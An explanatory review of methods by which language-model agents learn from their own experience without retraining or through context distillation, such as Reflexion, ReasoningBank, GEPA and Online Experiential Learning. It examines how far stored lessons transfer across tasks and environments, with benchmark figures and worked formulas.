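# Language-model agents that learn from their own experience: how far the learning transfers and where it fails

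## What does it mean for an AI agent to learn from its own experience?

An AI agent is a large language model that acts in an environment step by step, reading the result of each action before it chooses the next. The environment, such as a game, a web shop or a database, has its own rules and permitted actions. An agent learns from its own experience when something it keeps from earlier attempts, such as a written note or a change to its instructions, improves its performance in later ones. Language models do not do this by default. Their parameters stay fixed once training ends, and whatever an agent finds out during one attempt is lost unless something saves it.

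*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on one of the first such agents, quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of learning. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on T, as measured by P, improves with E. The definition leaves the choice of T open, so an agent that improves only on the single task it has just failed still satisfies it if T contains only that task.

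### The agent loop and one household task

Many later agents follow the loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. Here $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is the context, the text the model reads before it answers. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, and the loop repeats. ReAct also lets the model write "thoughts" between actions. A thought doesn't affect the environment, but it joins the context and so can shape what the agent does next. In practice the context also holds the task, some instructions and often a few worked examples.

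ALFWorld is the environment that appears most often in this research. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it from an existing household simulator. It covers 120 rooms, and the agent acts by typing commands such as "go to", "open" and "take". The simulator responds to each command with a stock sentence, which is "Nothing happens" if the command fails or changes nothing. There are six kinds of task. The simplest is to put an object somewhere, and others require the agent to clean, heat or cool the object first, or to examine it under a lamp.

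*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes the log of an agent told to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent starts in a bedroom, where it searches drawers before going to desk 1. It finds a mug and a desk lamp there and picks up the mug. Switching on the lamp would now finish the task. Instead, the agent writes a thought about where a lamp might be and tries to go to desk 1, where it already is. Nothing happens. It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has found one, and tries twice to use it before the attempt ends in failure.

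That attempt is an *episode*, one try at one task from start to finish. The log of its observations, actions and results is the *raw record* (many papers call it a "trajectory"). The agent then used the raw record to write a *lesson*, a short text meant to guide later episodes. It wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there first next time. On the second try, with the lesson in its context, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

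The lesson combined a correct fact with a doubtful diagnosis. The agent needed to know where the lamp was, not to change the order of its search, since in the successful episode it again took the mug first and turned to the lamp second. The model's *weights*, the learned parameters that change only through training, were the same in both episodes.

### Where an agent can keep what it has learned

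An agent's behavior in an episode depends on its weights, $\theta$, and its *harness*, $h$. The harness is everything around the model that a developer, or the agent itself, can edit without training: the prompt, the memory, files describing skills, and the code that runs the loop. An agent can learn through training, which changes $\theta$, or through updates to $h$ while $\theta$ stays frozen. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes learning without training as an update rule, in simplified notation $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, H_t)$, where $H_t$ is the experience collected from all episodes so far.

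The harness is worth splitting again, because a note that the agent reads when it seems relevant behaves differently from a rule or code that governs every episode. Chase (2026) draws a similar line in *Continual learning for AI agents*, a post on the blog of the agent-software company LangChain. In the coding agent Claude Code, for example, he counts the user's own notes and skill files as context, the program itself as the harness, and the underlying Claude model as the weights, all of which can store what the agent learns from experience.

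Text takes the least computation to write. One extra call to the model turned the failed mug episode into a lesson, which took effect in the next episode. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) adds that learning through text needs only a few attempts and that people can read what the agent has accumulated. They can also correct or delete it.

Lessons stored as text add to the agent's processing each time it reads them. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) compares a few lines of human advice with skill files that a method had built up from an agent's own records. The human lines added a median of 4% to the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. One 2,603-word skill file added 195%. The model can also read only as much as its context window holds, as *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026)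 points out. Shinn and colleagues kept just the last three lessons in ALFWorld for this reason. As a collection grows, old notes go stale, repeat one another or conflict, according to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026).

An edit to the rest of the harness also takes effect from the next episode onward. After the mug failure, a developer might add a standing rule to check the current desk before leaving it, or a few lines of code that interrupt the agent when it repeats a command that did nothing. Such a change affects every later task, including those it does not suit, so it needs testing. Meta-Harness, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues study, uses a coding agent to propose edits to the prompt, the memory, the skill files or the control code, and keeps an edit only if it raises accuracy on a set of validation tasks. Most of the resources therefore go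 to running the agent repeatedly to test the edits. However, the result need not be tied to one model. *ExpHarness* (2026) presents a learned harness that developers can carry over when a stronger model becomes available.

Changing the weights is slower and usually costs far more. It requires computing hardware, usually a lot of data, and access to the parameters, which the companies behind many leading models do not release. To fine-tune smaller models to act in the ReAct style, Yao and colleagues used 3,000 records of attempts that had reached the right answer. On a set of hard trivia questions, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat every prompting method they tried on a model with 62 billion. But Chen and colleagues call retraining after every session prohibitively expensive, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning on a handful of recent episodes weakens a model's general abilities.

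Knowledge gained through training takes up no room in the context. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes systems that use both approaches in sequence, collecting experience as text and periodically compressing it into the weights. One method is context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a text as it would with that text in its context. All three stores have side effects. Later learning can damage performance on earlier tasks (forgetting), and lessons from some tasks can hurt performance on others that the agent has yet to meet (interference).

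Papers in this field use terms loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses "model self-improvement" mainly for changes to the model's internal capabilities and "self-evolving agents" for systems that adapt through tools, memory and feedback. Many papers on self-evolving agents, including the one by Chen and colleagues, do not change the model's weights.

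### Four distances

The usual measure of learning is the *gain*: the agent's score with its accumulated experience minus its score on the same tasks without it. The gain depends on which tasks the researchers choose for the comparison. Four choices recur, each further from the original episode:

- A retry of the same task. The mug and the lamp are where they were before. Success here is *repair*.
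- A new task of the same kind. The agent has to examine a different object under a lamp, in a different room.
- A new kind of task in the same environment. The agent has to heat a mug in a microwave and put it on a coffee table.
- An unseen environment. The agent has to buy a mug from an online shop.

*Transfer* is improvement on anything other than a retry of the same task. Researchers measure it on *held-out tasks*, which the agent is tested on but never learns from.

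The mug lesson lets the agent succeed when it retries the same task, but it would mislead the agent in a different room. Shridhar and colleagues print a walkthrough of another lamp task, in which the player must examine an alarm clock. That bedroom also has a desk 1, but its lamp is on a side table, so an agent that followed the mug lesson would look for the lamp on desk 1 and find alarm clocks, books and pencils instead. A more useful lesson for the new room would have been to pick up the object and then switch on a lamp while holding it, but the agent never wrote that down.

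Even this better rule is too specific to help with heating a mug, which involves no lamp. Another lesson from the failed episode might still carry over, for instance that "Nothing happens" can mean the agent is already standing where it asked to go. That lesson applies anywhere in ALFWorld, but not in a web shop, where the agent searches and clicks instead of walking to desks. The only advice that applies in all these settings is of the sort "check the result of the last action before going on", which may add almost nothing because a capable model may well do that already.

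The boundaries between these distances are not sharp. ALFWorld has one test set of 140 tasks in rooms familiar from training, with the objects moved around, and another of 134 tasks in new rooms. Both contain the same six kinds of task, but the second is clearly harder to prepare for. Shalev and colleagues, who train a model to write better prompts for an agent, split ALFWorld by kind of task instead. They worried that a model trained on one kind could memorise a good prompt for it and reproduce that prompt at test time, which would look like learning on any new task of the same kind.

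*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three learning methods in four environments. Lessons from failed episodes often helped on a retry but rarely brought lasting improvement on held-out tasks. An average gain can hide this failure to generalize. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long streams of related tasks, one agent scored 3.46 points higher when it was free to learn than when it was frozen. With one group of tasks excluded, it scored 1.68 points lower.

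### The environments

Twelve environments supply most of the evidence in the research on this question.

| Environment | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Carry out household tasks in simulated rooms through text commands |
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that matches a customer's request in a simulated online shop |
| WebArena | Complete tasks on working copies of websites, among them a shop, a forum and GitLab |
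| ScienceWorld | Perform school-level science experiments in a text simulation |
| Frozen Lake | Cross a small grid of ice to a goal without stepping into a hole |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares; pulling is impossible, so one bad push can be final |
| BabyAI | Follow short instructions, such as fetching a coloured key, in a grid of rooms |
| TextCraft | Make items from Minecraft-style recipes through text commands |
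| SearchQA | Answer factual questions by querying a search engine |
| τ²-Bench | Help a simulated customer by talking and using tools, within a company's policy |
| BFCL | Serve a user's requests over several turns by calling software functions |
| BIRD | Turn questions in plain English into database queries |

An "unseen environment" can therefore be much like the one the agent learned in or very different from it. An agent that moves from ALFWorld to ScienceWorld still types commands to handle objects in rooms. If it moves to BIRD instead, it has to write SQL queries, and little stays the same except the loop of acting and observing the result.

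### From Reflexion to the "era of experience"

Three papers from 2023 established the approach, and each tested a different degree of transfer. Reflexion tested whether an agent's lessons help it when it retries the same task. Its agent solved 130 of ALFWorld's 134 test tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, while an agent that retried without writing lessons stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. On WebShop, the method failed even for retries. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds on 100 shopping requests because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its lessons were of little help.

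Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing small programs, and saved the programs that worked in a library for later use. They then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen. It solved each task in all three attempts. A version without the library succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts, but needed about 26 to 36 rounds of prompting per task, compared with 18 to 21 for the full agent. The numbers are rough because there were so few attempts, but they suggest that the saved programs mostly saved time on tasks the model could already solve without them.

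ExpeL allowed only one attempt per test task. Its agent first practised on a set of training tasks, compared its failures with its successes, and wrote a list of general lessons. On new ALFWorld tasks it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 40% for a plain ReAct agent. Zhao and colleagues also took lessons from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and applied them to FEVER, which involves checking whether a claim is true. Success rose from 63% to 70%. This was a fairly easy test of transfer, because both tasks use the same Wikipedia tool and GPT-4 had used FEVER examples to rewrite the lessons. Without those examples, the success rate was 65%.

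The idea reached a wider audience in April 2025 through the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver was a key developer of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes actions leading to reward more likely. They predicted that a new generation of agents would reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience, whereas earlier language models had learned from human-written text. The essay is a forecast and does not establish how far such learning transfers.

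This matters in practice for an agent that stays in service for months. Chen and colleagues note that new tasks, tools and ways of working keep appearing after the weights are frozen, and that the agent has to learn them without losing its existing knowledge. Such an agent will seldom get the same task twice in exactly the same form, so repair is of little use to it, and most of what it could gain from its records depends on transfer.

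## How does an agent reuse experience without retraining?

An agent can improve without changing its weights if it saves something from each episode and reads it in later ones. In most methods, the agent attempts a task, an evaluator judges the attempt, and a model writes a lesson from the raw record and stores it. On the next task, the agent retrieves some of the stored lessons into its context. The design of each step affects which later tasks the lessons can help with.

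### The cycle step by step

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept the handling of lessons simple in *ReasoningBank*, so their system is easy to follow. Its agent starts with an empty store, receives tasks one at a time and normally tries each of them once. ExpeL's agent retried its training tasks to compare failures with successes. Retrying gives the model more to learn from, but an agent that has sent a customer the wrong email cannot start over. Ouyang and colleagues also tried five parallel attempts per task and had the model compare the five to write its lessons. On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%.

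The next choice is who judges the attempt. ALFWorld reports whether an attempt succeeded, but a website usually doesn't, so ReasoningBank has the agent's own model label each attempt "success" or "failure" from the record and the final page. On the shopping tasks, this judge was right 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much its errors matter by replacing it with labels of known accuracy. Results were similar between 70% and 90% accuracy, and best with perfect labels. Errors in this range may matter little because part of the lessons' value comes from information about how the site works, which holds whether or not the attempt succeeded.

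The model writes the lessons using one of two prompts. After a success, it explains why the attempt worked, and after a failure, it looks for the cause and a way to prevent it. It may write up to three lessons per episode, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short body. The model is instructed to give advice that is not tied to a particular website or request. As the first section noted, such general advice may add nothing new for a capable model.

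ReasoningBank then adds the lessons to the store and never merges or deletes any. Each entry also contains the original task and the raw record. Ouyang and colleagues chose this so that the effects of more elaborate store management would not confound their results, but duplicates and wrong lessons stay in the store permanently.

To retrieve lessons, the system converts the text of the new task into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meaning. It then finds the past task with the closest embedding and takes the lessons from that episode. Because the system compares task descriptions, it will miss a useful lesson from a task worded quite differently. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that failed at retrieval. The framework had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it loaded only six entries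 before seeing each task, and those entries included the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions.

Finally, the retrieved lessons go into the agent's instructions. ReasoningBank tells the agent to discuss, before each action, whether to use each lesson. Agents may not follow the lessons they read, however.

On all 684 WebArena tasks, the lessons raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent also needed fewer steps. These are mostly new tasks in a familiar environment, and there is less evidence that the lessons help on tasks that differ more from the agent's past experience. Ouyang and colleagues cite gains on tasks that span several websites, but there are only 29 such tasks, and the lessons added one or two successes, depending on the model.

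ReasoningBank was also tested on Mind2Web, a set of tasks recorded on real websites, which has separate tests for new tasks, new sites and new domains. In the new-domain test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReasoningBank raised the share of correct individual steps from 31.9% to 36.6%, but the share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%. These tests may overstate how unfamiliar the tasks are to the agent. A task, site or domain counts as new if it is absent from Mind2Web's own training set, but ReasoningBank starts with an empty memory and learns from the test tasks as it goes, so some of its lessons may come from the same site.

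### Playbooks, prompts and programs

ReasoningBank gives the agent a few lessons at a time, while ACE (agentic context engineering) maintains one growing playbook of strategies, facts and warnings, which the agent reads as a whole. One model call attempts the task, a second reflects on the record of the attempt, and a third turns the reflection into entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook or updates existing entries, and each entry includes a count of how often it has helped or harmed. ACE doesn't have a model rewrite the whole playbook, because the model may suddenly compress it into a short summary and lose most of the detail.

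GEPA improves the agent's prompt instead of storing lessons. It runs the current prompt on a few training tasks, shows a model the raw records and any feedback, such as error messages, and asks it to rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set. The search could easily get stuck if it always built on the prompt with the best average score, so GEPA also builds on prompts that beat all the others on one or a few validation tasks. The finished prompt is the same for every task.

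Meta-Harness extends this search, including the check on validation tasks, to the rest of the harness. Its coding agent can read the code, scores and raw records of earlier versions before proposing a new one, and it could also change the retrieval rule.

The methods therefore differ in when they can catch bad advice. ReasoningBank adds its lessons untested, and ACE's counts build up only once an entry is in use. GEPA and Meta-Harness test changes before adopting them, which takes many runs and requires tasks with a reliable score. A change that passes can still do harm if later tasks differ from the validation tasks. Researchers usually evaluate ACE and GEPA on held-out tasks from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so the results mainly show how well they work on new tasks of the same kind.

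### Successful records as examples

An agent can also learn from its experience without writing lessons. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) stored the full raw record of every successful episode. They discarded the failures because a failed record contains both good and bad decisions, which someone has to separate before the agent can imitate the good ones. At each decision, the agent retrieves the most similar records by comparing goals, plans and current reasoning, and reads the few steps around the most similar moment. For example, an agent looking for a lamp sees what it did in earlier searches for a lamp.

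The tests used GPT-4o-mini in three environments: ALFWorld; Wordcraft, where the agent combines elements to make new ones; and InterCode-SQL, where it answers questions by querying a database.

| Success rate on held-out tasks | ALFWorld | Wordcraft | InterCode-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples from people | 73% | 55% | 75% |
| All of the agent's successes added | 89% | 64% | 79% |
| Best selection of those successes | 93% | 72% | 82% |

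In each case the agent had practiced on other tasks in the same environment. For ALFWorld, it started with 18 human-provided examples and was tested on the 134 tasks in new rooms. In Wordcraft, an agent that started without such examples never caught up with one that had them, even after 4,000 training tasks.

Most of the improvement came early. In ALFWorld, the agent reached 84% after 100 training tasks, and the next 3,400 added five points. GPT-4o, a larger model, scored 88% with the human examples alone, so experience from 3,500 tasks raised the smaller model's score about as much as switching to GPT-4o would have.

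Identical training runs produced stores of quite different quality. An early record shapes the agent's later attempts, and those attempts supply the next records, so small initial differences grow. Some records were also bad examples despite their success, because the agent had reached the goal in spite of a poor decision. To select better ones, Sarukkai and colleagues ran five copies of the agent and scored each record $\tau$ by what happened when an agent retrieved it:

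$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i} o_i f_i(\tau)}{\sum_{i} f_i(\tau)}$$

The sums run over the tasks $i$ for which an agent retrieved the record. $o_i$ is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 otherwise, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times the agent retrieved the record during that task. $Q$ is a weighted success rate, so a record that agents retrieve mainly for easy tasks scores well whatever its quality. The method limits this problem by comparing only records of the same training task and keeping the best one.

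### Choosing which lessons to read

Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, examined the retrieval step more closely. They used Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Its tasks take place in separate "universes" that share the apps and tools but contain different contacts, files and appointments. The agent, based on GPT-5-mini, learned from 244 tasks in eight universes, with one attempt at each. After each one, the environment reported success or failure, and the agent wrote a lesson that described a situation and recommended an action. One lesson was to look up attendees' addresses in the contacts app before emailing them.

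The test consisted of 76 tasks in two other universes. For each task, a language model picked 20 lessons from the store. Over three runs of every task, a plain ReAct agent succeeded 48.3% of the time and the agent with lessons 56.1%, a difference of 18 successes in 228 attempts. This is again a short transfer, because the tools and kinds of task were familiar and only the data was new.

The lessons mostly made the agent more consistent at tasks it could already solve some of the time. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 8.3 percentage points for tasks that involve carrying out actions and by 10.6 points for tasks that involve finding information, while the share it solved at least once rose much less. Similarly, Voyager's saved programs mainly sped up tasks that its model could manage without them.

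The comparisons by Allard and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that selective retrieval is essential. Without it, the agent still scored 53.8%, keeping 5.5 points of the 7.8-point gain. Selection helped a lot with carrying out actions (51.4% against 44.4%) but slightly hurt with finding information (60.7% against 63.1%). GPT-5.2 selected the lessons, and it is a stronger model than the one that acted on them. When embedding matching selected them instead, the agent scored 53.3%. An agent that has to select its own lessons might therefore gain less than 7.8 points.

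Gains were also small on τ²-Bench, where the success rate rose from 36.7% to 38.0% but fell slightly on telecom tasks. Allard and colleagues suspect that telecom tasks combine small problems in so many ways that a stored lesson rarely fits, and that simulated customers who operate their own devices make the outcome harder to predict.

### Using another agent's experience

An agent's own store covers only situations that agent has encountered. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets several agents learn from one another, including agents built on different frameworks. Sharing lessons is hard because advice to use a certain tool doesn't help an agent that lacks it, and frameworks differ in how they have the model reason. Two agents may also describe the same lesson in different words, or different lessons in similar words, and a lesson that helped one agent may not help another.

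XferAgent gives each agent a private store and adds one that all agents share. Before a lesson enters the shared store, the system removes the original task, the answer and the full record. It then looks for similar lessons of the same type (success or failure). If it finds only one match, or if one of several is clearly the closest, it merges the new lesson with that match. Otherwise it keeps the new lesson separate. The system also links related lessons, so an agent with a new task can start from lessons that resemble the task and follow links to others that a search based on the task's wording would miss.

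To rank a lesson found in both stores, the system combines the agent's own results with those of the others:

$$s = \frac{z + \kappa p}{n + \kappa}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks the agent has tried with the lesson in its prompt, $z$ is its total score on those tasks, $p$ is the lesson's score among other agents, and $\kappa$ sets how much weight their experience gets. Suppose $\kappa$ is 4, other agents score 0.75 with a lesson, and this agent has tried it once and failed. Then $s = (0 + 3)/5 = 0.6$. The score depends on other agents' results at first and increasingly on the agent's own. But each task's result counts toward every lesson in the prompt, including any that the agent ignored.

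Li and colleagues built the memory stores in advance and froze them for the main tests, which used other tasks from the same benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, accuracy with GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 48.2% without memory to 52.2% with XferAgent. All five rival memory systems scored lower than the agent without memory, including ReasoningBank at 46.2%. In ALFWorld, XferAgent scored 88.7%, compared with 84.7% without memory, but two rivals reached 88.3%, one task fewer out of 274.

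On GAIA, removing the shared store lowered the score by 5.3 points, while removing the private stores lowered it by only 1.3. Li and colleagues write that private experience contributed more, but by these figures shared experience did.

The differences are small enough for chance to matter. In a check on 45 GAIA questions, changing two of the settings that Li and colleagues varied did not affect which lessons the agent received, yet accuracy moved by as much as 11 points. The main test is larger, with 301 questions, but the gain there is 12 correct answers.

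In another experiment with agents from two frameworks, average accuracy on 60 held-out questions rose from 40.4% for groups of two to 47.2% for groups of four and 55.0% for groups of eight. Larger groups had also practiced on more questions, so the extra experience may explain the rise just as well as the sharing. Accuracy reached 74.6% when agents went through the same 165 questions three times, but that figure counts repeated tries at the same tasks, so it measures how well agents correct earlier mistakes.

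Shared stores can also lose information when several agents update them at the same time. Lorica describes a contract-analysis task in which agents updating one table this way preserved only 41 of 57 required facts. The store held all 57 when each contract had its own page and the terms were copied word for word.

### What models choose to write down

In the methods above, researchers largely decide in advance what the agent records. In *The components of agent memory* (2026), Anthropic gave its Claude models a folder for notes and mostly let them decide what to record. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese press account, compares two Claude models playing the video game Pokémon Red. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a short overview file,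 and had won four badges.

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it came across. Many of these notes soon went out of date, and the agent spent more and more time going through them. At one point it started a fourth "main" folder, then created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out of its notes anything the screen shows every turn, such as its money and position. It kept plans, routes and rules it had worked out. For example, after seven throws in a row failed to catch an easy Pokémon, it noted that changing the timing of the button presses had solved the problem.

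Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so the badge counts alone do not show how much its notes helped. Anthropic's tests on Continual Learning Bench are more informative. In one task, the model answers questions about a database, sees the correct answer after each and can leave a note for later sessions. Sonnet 4.6 filled its folder with unchecked guesses about its mistakes. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had checked, and Sonnet 5 labeled confirmed answers and wrote corrections for wrong ones. Opus 5 was the first to turn its mistakes into tested rules for later questions. Most of its notes contained a rule, the evidence for it and warnings about pitfalls.

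Before answering, Sonnet 4.6 also read its notes less than half the time, whereas the newer Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read them first and to test its guesses, its score nearly doubled. The model stayed the same, so the improvement came from how it used its memory. But the same kind of instruction can hurt a stronger model. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when told to record only failures.

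Even an agent that takes notes selectively can record false information. In one Pokémon run, Claude noted that a building it used as a landmark was east of a mountain, when it was to the west. Claude therefore concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, went the wrong way three times, and did not reach the next city. Anthropic then had Claude compare its notes with the raw record between sessions, a process the company calls "dreaming". Claude found and corrected the error, and then reached the city using the new note. This is a single case, but Claude could not have corrected the note this way if the harness had kept only the notes.

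## How does an agent train on lessons it wrote itself?

Context distillation trains lessons into the weights, so the agent no longer needs to retrieve or read them. It uses two copies of the model, a *teacher* with the lessons in its context and a *student* without them. Training moves the student's choices toward the teacher's. The two copies usually start with identical weights, so any difference between their choices comes from the lessons.

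The main design choice is which copy writes the text the student trains on. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher assesses it. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the answer and the student learns to reproduce it.

### Online Experiential Learning

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) introduces an on-policy method for models already in use. The team had in mind a company that receives logs from its customers but cannot run the customers' software. The logs contain text, such as error messages, but no scores.

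The process runs in rounds. The agent plays a number of games and saves the raw records. The same model then reads the records one at a time and writes new lessons after each:

$$e_i = [e_{i-1};\, e'_i]$$

Here $e_{i-1}$ is the text so far, $e'_i$ is the new part, and the brackets mean that it goes at the end. The prompt asks for rules and winning strategies useful on any map, not just the current one. As in ReasoningBank, earlier lessons are never removed, although the text stops growing at 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. Dong and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random seeds to get ten lesson texts.

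For training, the system takes a second batch of records and cuts each one at every point where the agent had to move. The student reads the game up to that point, without any lessons, and writes a new answer containing its reasoning and a move. The system never plays this move, so training does not need access to the game. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with one of the ten lesson texts in its context. At each token position in the student's answer, the teacher computes the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The updated model then plays again, and its new records start the next round.

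### The loss, worked for one token

The quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\right]$$

$n$ is the number of tokens in the student's answer. For the token at position $t$, $p_t$ is the set of probabilities that the student gives to the possible tokens, based on the game so far and the part of the answer already written. $q_t$ is the teacher's set for the same position, based on the same text plus a lesson text drawn at random from the ten. Training changes the student's weights, $\theta$, and leaves the teacher's alone. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many games, lesson texts and answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities $p$ is from another set $q$:

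$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v} p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the possible tokens $v$. The divergence is zero if the two sets agree exactly and positive otherwise. To save computation, Dong and colleagues include only the 256 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probabilities.

Suppose the agent is in the top-left corner of Frozen Lake with a hole to its right, and the next token must be "right" or "down". The teacher has read that H marks a hole, so it gives "right" a probability of 0.2 and "down" 0.8. The student gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence is

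$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8}\approx 0.877-0.294\approx 0.58$$

The divergence is in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. After some training, the student gives "right" a probability of 0.3 and "down" 0.7, and the divergence falls to $0.122-0.093\approx 0.03$.

This method corrects every token of every answer, whereas a reward for winning would arrive only once per game. But the loss measures only agreement with the teacher. If a false lesson made the teacher prefer "right", training would move the student toward the hole just as steadily.

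### Results on two games

Dong and colleagues tested the method on text versions of Frozen Lake and Sokoban, after removing the rules from both games' instructions. They told the agent only that it was the P on the grid, that it should reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and which commands moved it. The agent had to find out for itself that H was a hole, or that Sokoban involved pushing a box, so its lessons had to supply information that an ordinary prompt would have included.

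Without any experience, an agent using Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 7.5% of Sokoban games, and one using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 7.3% of Frozen Lake games.

| Game and source of experience | In context | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, raw records | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Sokoban, the agent's own lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, a larger model's lessons | 18.0% | 22.7% |
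| Frozen Lake, the agent's own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Training the student on the lessons worked better than keeping them in the context, even though the teacher was the same model with the lessons in its context. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the second batch of records, which gave the student positions that the lessons were not based on. Using ten lesson texts may also help, because a mistake in only one of them has little effect on the average.

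Raw records helped a little when placed in the context and hardly at all after training. On Frozen Lake, the small model learned more from its own lessons than from lessons written by Qwen3-4B. Dong and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's lessons may describe strategies that a weaker one cannot carry out. But they compare only one pair of models, and the two sets of lessons may also have differed in other ways.

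Further rounds raised the success rate again. On Frozen Lake, the agent's answers also shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round. The researchers ran two rounds on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each model improved in both.

Some of the lessons are wrong. Dong and colleagues print four lessons written by the Sokoban agent, which describe the box as an obstacle and the target square as a place for the agent itself to reach. None mentions pushing. Other advice in the same lessons is sound, such as checking the current board before each move and avoiding walls. An agent that heads straight for the target will also push the box onto it when the box is directly between them. The success rate can therefore more than double even if the agent doesn't understand the game.

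### Are the test maps new?

The success rates come from 128 maps that Dong and colleagues describe as held out. For Frozen Lake, it is doubtful that these maps were new to the agent. The grid is 3×3 with two holes, and in the game's original instructions the start is at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. That leaves seven squares for the holes:

$$\binom{7}{2}=21$$

In two of these 21 layouts, the holes cut off the start or the goal, so at most 19 can be solved. A test set of 128 maps must contain many repeats. One round of training for the small model used 1,280 games, so each layout would come up about 61 times if the game draws them at random. The test layouts would differ from the training layouts only if the researchers had deliberately kept some layouts out of training. They do not describe doing this, so the result may be closer to repair than to transfer.

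The fixed corners also make a narrow lesson look like a general one. Every solvable layout has a route of four moves, two to the right and two down. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same grid size and number of holes, and one of its printed lessons is to move right and then down to the third row. This is good advice while the goal is in the bottom-right corner. If the goal moved to the bottom left, the lesson would mislead the agent, like the lesson about the lamp on desk 1.

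Sokoban is a better test because its 6×6 board allows many starting positions. Even if walls fill the whole border, there are 3,360 ways to place the agent, one box and one target on the remaining 16 squares. Most test boards are therefore probably new, but the symbols, rules and board size stay the same, so this is transfer to new tasks of the same kind.

Dong and colleagues also report that the method preserves "out-of-distribution" performance. They measured this with IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things such as the format or length of an answer. The lessons about holes and boxes are unrelated to such instructions, so a steady score shows that training did not damage an existing ability. This is an advantage of on-policy training, but it does not show that the agent can use its experience from one game in another. Showing that would require training on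 one game and testing on the other, whereas the researchers trained and tested on each game separately.

### Choosing the lessons before training

Ye and colleagues introduced the loss that Online Experiential Learning uses, and their experiments show that much depends on the quality of the lessons. They created 300 lesson texts per task. In one setting, they trained on texts drawn at random. In another, they tested each text in the model's context on 128 validation games and trained only on the best.

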